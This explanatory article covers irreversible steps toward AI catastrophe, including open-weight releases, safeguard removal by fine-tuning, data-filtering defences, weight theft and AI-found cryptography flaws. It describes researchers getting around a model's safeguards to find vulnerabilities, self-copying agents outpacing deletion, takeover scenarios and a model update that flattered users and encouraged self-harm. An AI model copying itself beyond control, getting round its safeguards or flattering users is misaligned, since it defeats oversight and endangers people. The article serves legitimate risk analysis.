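# Irreversible steps toward AI catastrophe: released weights, published methods, self-copying agents and arms races

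## What makes a step toward catastrophe irreversible?

In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an irreversible step is an action after which people cannot restore the earlier state, or can do so only too late or with too much difficulty for it to be useful. Four such actions come up often: a company puts a trained AI model online for anyone to download, a researcher publishes a method that makes dangerous systems easier to build, an AI agent installs working copies of itself on computers its makers do not control, and a government or company commits itself to outpacing its rivals.

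None of these steps is a catastrophe in itself, but each may remove a chance to prevent one, whether an engineered epidemic, a wave of cyberattacks on essential services, or a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

### Weights, hosting and release

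A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an output. Training sets the weights and is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other large file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it.

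Developers decide who gets a model's weights. The weights of a hosted model stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor the traffic, cut off a user, fix a fault for everybody at once, or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, out of the developer's sight. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers keep back the training data and code that would let others rebuild the model from scratch. The weights matter most for risk because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model. Licence terms do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which their licence explicitly forbade.

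Repurposing mostly means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. A software firm might fine-tune a general model to take better medical notes. The same procedure can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and it costs very little compared with the original training. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. So a developer who publishes weights is in effect also releasing every model that other people can make from them.

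Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors than anyone can monitor or bargain with. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in mid-2025. Most of them are weak, but the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The paper also describes an August 2025 test in which OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk.

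### Four questions to ask of a step

Specialists in environmental law and nuclear disarmament, who have worked with the word "irreversible" for longer than people in AI have, treat it as a matter of degree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that irreversibility may be "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and that the useful question is how much reversal would cost. A logged forest can be regrown at some expense, while an extinct species cannot be brought back.

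Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, consider one disarmament step more irreversible than another if undoing it takes more time and resources. Suppose two states give up their highly enriched uranium, the kind that bombs need. One locks it in a store under seal and the other dilutes it to a lower enrichment. Both stockpiles are out of use, but the first state could recover its stockpile much more easily. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, adds that reversal takes intent as well as capacity. The paper treats "total" irreversibility as unattainable, since a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons eventually, so people can only aim for an adequate degree of it.

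Applied to AI, this comes down to four questions about any step.

1. Who could undo it? Sometimes the actor who took the step can, sometimes only several governments acting together, sometimes nobody.
2. What would remain afterwards? A company can delete a model and still leave behind copies, or people who have learned how to build another.
3. What would undoing it cost? Money counts here, and so do the uses people would lose and the political effort of getting others to agree.
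4. How long does the chance last? A remedy that works on the first day may be worthless a month later.

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can quickly withdraw the model by itself, though it would lose revenue and annoy customers. Withdrawal doesn't undo whatever users already got out of the model. The option lasts only as long as the company holds the only copies, which depends on its security as well as its intentions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though they warn that present defences may not hold against the best-resourced attackers. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way because no single party holds all the copies.

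The answer to the fourth question depends on the timescale, which fields set differently. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 scientific articles that used the idea substantively and found that only a quarter defined it. They distinguish a categorical sense, where return is impossible, from a relative one, where return takes too long to matter to the people concerned. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the relative sense. Its latest glossary counts a disturbed system as irreversibly changed if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest", which for the climate can mean centuries or millennia.

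AI changes fast enough that a delay of a few years can make a step effectively irreversible. If downloadable models match today's best closed ones within a year, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate will arrive when the capability it was supposed to contain is already widespread.

Muti and colleagues observe that several disarmament measures, each fairly easy to reverse, can be hard to reverse as a set, because a state would have to undo all of them and others would have more chance to notice. Steps toward catastrophe can combine in the same way. A company that has ordered the chips, hired the staff and promised investors a product could go back on any one of these, but it would find it harder to go back on all of them together.

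### The step and the catastrophe

A step can be irreversible without being dangerous. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but doesn't call for special precautions. Many open-weight releases are probably similar. A small model that translates a neglected language may stay in circulation permanently and do no harm, while being useful to people who could never have paid to train one.

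Many dangerous steps can be reversed. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans describes two inventions by the chemist Thomas Midgley: the refrigerant freon, which damaged the ozone layer, and anti-knock petrol, which spread lead pollution. Governments eventually judged that the harms outweighed the benefits and forced a shift to substitutes that cost more at the time. These steps were reversible because factories could stop making the products. But a reversible step can still have lasting results, as it did for people who had already breathed the lead.

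An irreversible step can also come long before the catastrophe. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the date to care about is the point of no return, rather than the day AI systems seize power from people. The point of no return is the day on which people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it by much, and it might fall years before the milestones forecasters usually watch for. Whether a given day is such a point depends on what means of turning back exist and who holds them, which is why the test above begins with who could undo the step.

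A commitment point, the last moment at which an actor can still decline an irreversible step, is easier to locate. For a release of weights, it is the moment before the upload. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) has a developer suspend the release if it finds beforehand that the model crosses a red line. If the developer finds this after release, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem, because no one can act on the release itself anymore. Developers can make this change less abrupt with a staged release, giving access to progressively larger groups and deciding again before each expansion.

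American environmental law has used a similar idea for decades. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. According to Sunstein, courts insist that agencies study the environmental effects before making such commitments.

At the commitment point, nobody may know which kind of step it is. A model that looks harmless in the developer's tests may become dangerous after someone else fine-tunes it, and Özcan and colleagues warn that people may learn that a model crossed a threshold only after its release and misuse. The problem can also develop gradually. Developers and regulators often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions, each acceptable, can add up to a large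 one. If such a series ended in catastrophe, no single step would be the cause.

### Four sources of permanence

Steps become hard to undo for different reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about another.

Some steps are irreversible because nobody can recall every copy of what was released. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a developer deletes the weights it released, the copies other people have downloaded remain, as do any copies made from those. These copies are perfect, and the people who hold them don't have to tell anyone.

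Knowledge is even harder to take back than a file. States can dismantle every nuclear warhead, but, as Muti and colleagues put it, they cannot erase or forget how to split the atom. Ritchie adds that a nuclear arsenal also depends on practical know-how, trained recruits, working laboratories and experienced staff, all of which erode unless someone spends money and effort to maintain them. Whether a published AI method can be lost depends largely on whether it is more like the physics or the practical know-how.

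Environmental scientists speak of a tipping point when change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating past some threshold. The review by Buhr and colleagues includes the case of grassland that has turned into juniper woodland. Ecologists who want the grass back have to find out whether the change is irreversible or only hysteretic, meaning that the land will recover, but only with a larger push than easing the original pressure to its old level. A self-copying agent, an AI system that can install working copies of itself on other computers without human help, could present a similar problem. Unlike a downloaded file, which does nothing until somebody runs it, such an agent could replace copies as defenders deleted them, so defenders would have to delete copies faster than the agent made them.

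A step can also become irreversible because rivals react to it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States built and used its own. After that, scrapping the whole American arsenal would not have restored the situation of 1945. The AI equivalent may be called a race posture, meaning the investments, doctrines and promises by which an actor prepares to get ahead of others. Those others then respond with their own.

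Other people's reactions can be hard to undo even when they aren't hostile. Gans describes how the choice of light-water reactors for nuclear submarines led private companies to invest in the same design for power stations, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were likely to be safer. As light-water reactors improved, the alternatives fell behind and switching became expensive. This source of irreversibility differs from the others because the obstacle is other people's decisions, which they can change. Muti and colleagues argue that states keep some capacity to rearm when they doubt that others are complying, and that credible inspection gives them less reason to do so.

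A single step can be irreversible for several of these reasons. Publishing the weights of a powerful model spreads copies, teaches other researchers something about how to build the next one, and may prompt a competitor to publish too. Getting a website to take down the file would remove only some of the copies, and it would not undo what researchers had learned or how competitors had responded.

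### Guarding the step or the outcome

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proven a serious harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the most quoted wording to the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

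Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. If one option yields 7 or 6, depending on how the world turns out, and another yields 15 or 5, the rule favors the first because 6 is better than 5, even though that means giving up the chance of 15. That looks too timid in this example, so defenders of the rule say it should be used only under special conditions.

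The Rio wording, "serious or irreversible", covers two kinds of harm, and Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) splits it into two principles. For irreversible harms, regulators who lack information should give something up to keep a choice open until they know more (economists call the worth of keeping it open "option value"). For catastrophic harms, they should take special precautions against the worst case. With AI, the two principles can lead to different rules. A rule aimed at irreversible steps would make developers justify every release of weights, including many harmless ones. A rule aimed at catastrophic outcomes would leave harmless releases alone, but somebody would have to recognise the dangerous ones before the commitment point, using tests that may not reveal what others will later make of the model.

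Sunstein holds that irreversibility alone does not justify a highly precautionary approach; the change must also be large and for the worse. That is hard to dispute once the consequences are known, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide on a release before then. Should they take precautions against an irreversible step before anyone can show where it leads, or only to the extent that there is evidence it leads to catastrophe?

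## Can released model weights be taken back?

Whether released weights can be taken back depends partly on how far the release has gone, because developers lose control of them in stages. Developers who host a model instead keep most of that control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

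### From upload to private use

A release starts when a developer uploads the files to a hosting site. Until somebody downloads them, the developer can undo the release by deleting them. That chance might last days for an obscure model, but only minutes for one that people are waiting for. A developer can't count on it, so the commitment point comes before the upload.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer can post a corrected version, add a warning, tighten the licence or delete the page, but none of this changes the copies people already have. Makers of ordinary software have the same problem, but a flaw in ordinary software usually endangers its users, so they want the fix. If a model's flaw is that it will help plan a cyberattack, it endangers other people, and a user who wants that help has good reason to keep the flawed version.

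The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Developers can publish filters with the weights to catch dangerous requests and answers, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can easily disable the filters.

Next, people copy the files to other sites. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta got some copies taken down, but others stayed in circulation. Takedowns still help, since a model that no major site offers is harder to find. But the developer depends on other companies, often in other countries, to look for copies and remove them. Hugging Face already struggles to identify and remove models that break its rules.

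People also modify the copies. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer looking for modified copies of its model may not recognise them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. One of the report's cases is Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Anysphere built its flagship Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent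 developer identified the base model.

Researchers are developing ways to mark weights so that an owner can recognise them later, and statistical tests of whether two models have a common ancestor. These tools could help a developer enforce a licence or find out how far a model has spread, but they wouldn't remove any copies.

Finally, people run the model on machines that nobody else can see. According to IANS, the House investigators found a Chinese military project that planned to use four Chinese companies' models on a network with no internet connection. A patch, licence change or recall notice would have no effect there unless the operators chose to act on it. A government could still ban a model and punish people it caught using it, but only the machine's owner can delete the file.

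### The shutdown of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent it under its export control powers.

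Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. The company trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports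 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been lifted.

A single company undid a worldwide release within hours, fixed the fault on its own servers and restored access less than three weeks later. Fable 5 users didn't have to install anything. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licensing if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or circumstances change.

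The shutdown could not undo whatever users had already got out of the models in three days, though Anthropic had some means of finding out, because it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards. It is unclear whether the shutdown prevented much. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the government withdrew a capability that people could easily get elsewhere.

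The episode also showed a drawback of being able to shut a model down. Anthropic objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and had cut off a product used by hundreds of millions of people without a transparent legal process. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt practically all new releases. A government can order a shutdown by mistake or for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. But officials can lift a shutdown order, as they did here, while a developer who publishes dangerous weights by mistake can't get them back.

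### How long built-in safeguards last

A developer can't filter or patch an open-weight model after release, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. Most developers add it at the end of training, by teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests or "unlearn" certain facts. Other people can often undo this with a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, each of which slightly adjusts the weights on a batch of examples. Researchers who invent new defences often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last for several hundred steps when other teams test them.

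One explanation is that late training mostly hides an ability without removing it, so further training can uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material at all. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full collection of documents and removed documents related to biological threats before training others.

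They drew up a list of telltale terms and used it to pick out suspect documents. In the strictest version, they dropped every suspect document, 8.4 percent of the main training collection. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on the suspect documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The researchers measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on this set, against 25 percent for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version,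 and their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

Then the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't weaken the filtered models, but it quickly weakened the safeguards added after training. So data filtering protects fairly well against the problem Özcan and colleagues warned about, in which well-meaning users remove protections by accident.

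Filtering works less well against determined attackers. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered model. A safeguard added after training helped with this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find dangerous passages for the model could also read them without it. That is reassuring only if a model ignorant of a subject is also poor at finding and understanding material on it, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

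The models in the study were also small and deliberately cheap to train, and they performed well below the best open models of their size. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive content. It may not suit cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. OpenAI's researchers examined a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

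Work published in late 2026 makes the financial barrier look lower. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave, and developers usually release them with open weights. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins, which made them worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

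The filter had a greater effect on larger models and was harder to undo in them, which is somewhat encouraging. The model with 3 billion weights was twenty times the size of the one with 150 million, but recovery took between thirty and eighty times as much computing. If the trend continues, recovery will be much more expensive for the largest models, although the starting point is a few dollars.

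In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also pushed the model away from the unwanted subject while it was learning everything else. They used ordinary medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but if fine-tuning the *Deep Ignorance* models also took 20 times as much text, the cost would rise only from under $100 to under $2,000.

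Removing knowledge from a model also may not guarantee lasting protection, because how much a model knows doesn't determine how quickly it can relearn. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers retrained two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two versions of the same filtered model finished 8.7 percentage points apart on the biology questions after the same retraining. The researchers also constructed a mathematical case in which a model trained on completely filtered data regains the missing ability in a single step.

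But computing may not be the main expense. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding good text to retrain on would be harder. The harmless biology dataset they used and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset of truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of that work an attacker could skip. The work might not be an obstacle for a state laboratory.

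Even a very durable safeguard would not let a developer take a release back. It would limit what the developer releases, and only for dangers that somebody thought of before training began. Few developers publish evidence of how durable their safeguards are. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer fine-tuned it for harm and reported the results before release. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that people can strip the safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars.

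### Depending on a released model

A release can also become hard to reverse because people come to rely on it. The House report of November 20, 2026, by the Republican chairs of the two committees, is about American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairs warn that once such models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

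The years and billions in the chairmen's foreword refer to a past case, the removal of Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE threatened those networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear a repeat, and they consider AI models harder to trace than equipment on a mast. But they describe replacing a model as months of work.

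The companies' own evidence suggests that they could replace their Chinese models in months or less. DoorDash, the food delivery firm, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each. It told the committees that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and in another system that summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It would have to test any replacement against a great deal of existing work, but a large company could manage that.

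Moving a whole economy off Chinese models is harder, mainly because nobody has a list of the businesses that use them. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so spending records are a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models. A customer of Cursor might have been relying on a Chinese model without knowing it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models are inside a product, and want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. Both measures would be much easier to carry out before a company adopts a model than after.

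With enough money and time, a company that depends on a released model can switch to another and fully reverse its own position, but no one can undo the copying, so the file remains in circulation. Hosted models create dependence too, as Fable 5's users found in June when access ended without notice. A downloaded model is safer to build on in that respect, since it keeps working if the developer changes its terms. The chairmen worry about the terms of later versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

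Dependence on a released model makes every other remedy harder to carry out. If officials found a serious danger in a popular open-weight model and asked hosting sites to remove it, they would be asking thousands of businesses to find a substitute at the same time. Those businesses would probably object, and some would keep using the copies they had.

### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights has the same result as a release, but the developer doesn't choose it. The developer can only decide beforehand whether to train such a model and how well to guard it. Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025, but in testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood alleged a state-backed Chinese campaign to extract and steal American AI technology.

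Much of what the American accusations describe is imitation rather than theft of weights. According to the House report, Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American hosted models, then used those answers to reproduce some of the models' abilities. An imitator gets only an approximation and still has to pay for training, and the American company can interfere by closing the accounts it finds. Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model at once and doesn't depend on access that the developer can cut off.

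A stolen model might spread less widely than a released one. A government that stole a model would probably want to keep its advantage, so the copies might remain in a few guarded places, and other governments would at least know whom to bargain with. But they could not easily confirm that the thief had kept a promise to delete the model, because a hidden copy takes up very little room. If the thief published the weights or lost them to someone else, the situation would be the same as after an open release.

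In other ways, theft could be worse than a public release. After a public release, everybody knows the model is out, and defenders can download and study it. A developer may not discover a theft for months. The stolen model was also probably never prepared for use outside its developer's servers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and Fable 5 was safe for the public partly because classifiers and monitoring ran alongside it. A thief who took only the weights would not take those safeguards, and could remove much of the remaining protection by fine-tuning. If Anthropic then switched the model off, its customers, including those using it for defence, would lose access, while the thief's copy would keep working.

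### Does a released model fade?

Released weights last as long as anyone keeps a copy, but they may not stay useful that long. For one thing, running a very large model takes expensive hardware. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and its documentation, as quoted by HaystackID, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, just holding the model in memory would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware. They can rent it, but then the data centre's operator has some chance of noticing what they are doing, which restores a little of the oversight the developer lost.

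This limits who can misuse the largest models, but it is little obstacle to a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. It also does little to prevent misuse of smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one such chip at half a byte per weight. The cost of running any given release will probably keep falling as chips improve and people find ways to compress models or train smaller ones to do the same work.

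Released models become outdated because their knowledge stops at the end of training and users move on to better models. But the same results that count against filtering show that people can update an old model by fine-tuning it on new material or including that material in a prompt. Casper and colleagues add that modest extra training, or letting a model reason for longer, can take its abilities well beyond what its makers advertised. A released model might therefore become more dangerous for a while before it falls behind. Open-weight models often fall behind because someone has released a stronger one, which makes the old model less important but doesn't make anyone safer.

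The better reason to expect the danger to shrink is that defenders improve. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous when it can find flaws nobody has fixed. Once defenders have searched the same programs with models at least as good and fixed the flaws they found, the old model has less to find. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed in June were minor and already known. Keeping a powerful model hosted and restricted for a few months can give defenders time to do that work, even if an equivalent model becomes public later.

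Defenders may have little time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. In September 2026, according to the House report, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American makers had judged it too dangerous for general release. Five months is enough time to fix the most important programs, but many organisations take far longer to install fixes. Attackers also don't need the best model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a network-probing tool that ran on a model from China's DeepSeek.

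Defenders have fewer quick fixes in biology than in software. Software companies can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to go through trials, production and distribution, and people have to agree to take it. If a released model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it would still be about as useful for that several years later, unless governments had made the materials much harder to get or their populations much better protected.

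## Can a published method or discovery be withdrawn?

Nobody can withdraw a discovery once other people have understood it. A journal can retract a paper, but that only withdraws the journal's endorsement. Readers keep their copies and remember what they learned. Released weights can't be withdrawn either, but knowledge and files differ in other ways that affect how long a secret lasts and how much harm it does when it gets out.

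Knowledge is easy to copy. The weights of a very large model take up terabytes, but the central idea of a training method might fit into a sentence that one researcher mentions to another over lunch. Removing the method from a website would not stop it from spreading this way.

Other people can also make the same discovery independently. Nobody will arrive at the exact weights of Claude Mythos 5 by accident, but groups working on the same problem often reach the same answer within a few years of each other. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way to encrypt a message to someone without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret, but four years later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same system, RSA, which became one of the foundations of internet security.

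A government can sometimes keep a piece of mathematics out of public view for much longer than that. By 1974 designers at IBM knew a powerful way of attacking ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept quiet about it after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique around 1990. A foreign agency may have discovered it before then but would have kept quiet too.

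A published method can also be useless to a reader who lacks the resources to apply it. Someone who downloads weights gets a working model, but someone who reads how a company trained it still needs chips, data and experienced engineers. Publishing a method for training large models therefore helps well-funded companies and governments much more than a criminal gang. That is reassuring about terrorism but not about arms races, which are between those same companies and governments.

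### When publishing does more harm than good

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen (a data hazard), or only a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb (an idea hazard). An attention hazard arises when somebody points out the dangerous part of what is already public, which saves an attacker the work of finding it. A company can therefore create a hazard by announcing a discovery, even if it withholds every detail.

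In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask whether publishing a result would help attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or lack the skill and resources to apply it. It helps defenders more if many of them would start working on a solution, a good solution exists, and they can get everyone to adopt it.

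Researchers can usually publish software flaws safely because they first tell the maker and wait for a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the same practice will work for them. If someone publishes a method for generating convincing fake videos, no company can issue a patch that makes viewers harder to fool. A result that is dangerous today may still become harmless once defenders have replaced whatever it attacks.

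### The cryptography findings of 2026

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard to solve in practice. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography each depend on a different one. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics. Organisations have begun switching, though many expect it to take years.

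Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. This was an easy case for publishing because neither attack affected any system in use. Attackers got nothing they could use immediately, while the people choosing new standards learned which designs to distrust.

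AI companies then disclosed discoveries that did affect "some cryptography currently in use", the NSA and two other American agencies announced on December 2. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes a separate NSA notice from the same day that called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid".

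The companies gave their own account in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Researchers at each company, working independently, were testing unreleased models when they discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online. These flaws are mathematical and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

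On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause, and the reports of one rely on unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that neither the companies nor the NSA had publicly confirmed or denied the report as of the next day.

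Three days later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had reportedly told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government reportedly asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had.

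Two people told Reuters that all three companies had done so, Google in November and, according to one of the two people, Anthropic in October. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried the Reuters report. The same people said the NSA was considering two rules. One would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and the other would let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

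The request seems well supported, since several news organisations reported it and nobody involved has denied it. How far each company complied is less certain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm a pause either, but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results.

#### Withholding a method and pausing the research

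The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that people have good reason to trust a cryptographic system only after many others have tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would hold back legitimate researchers without stopping adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers with no such stake would make the same argument. The companies cited her approvingly in their joint statement, which is hard to reconcile with reports that they had already paused.

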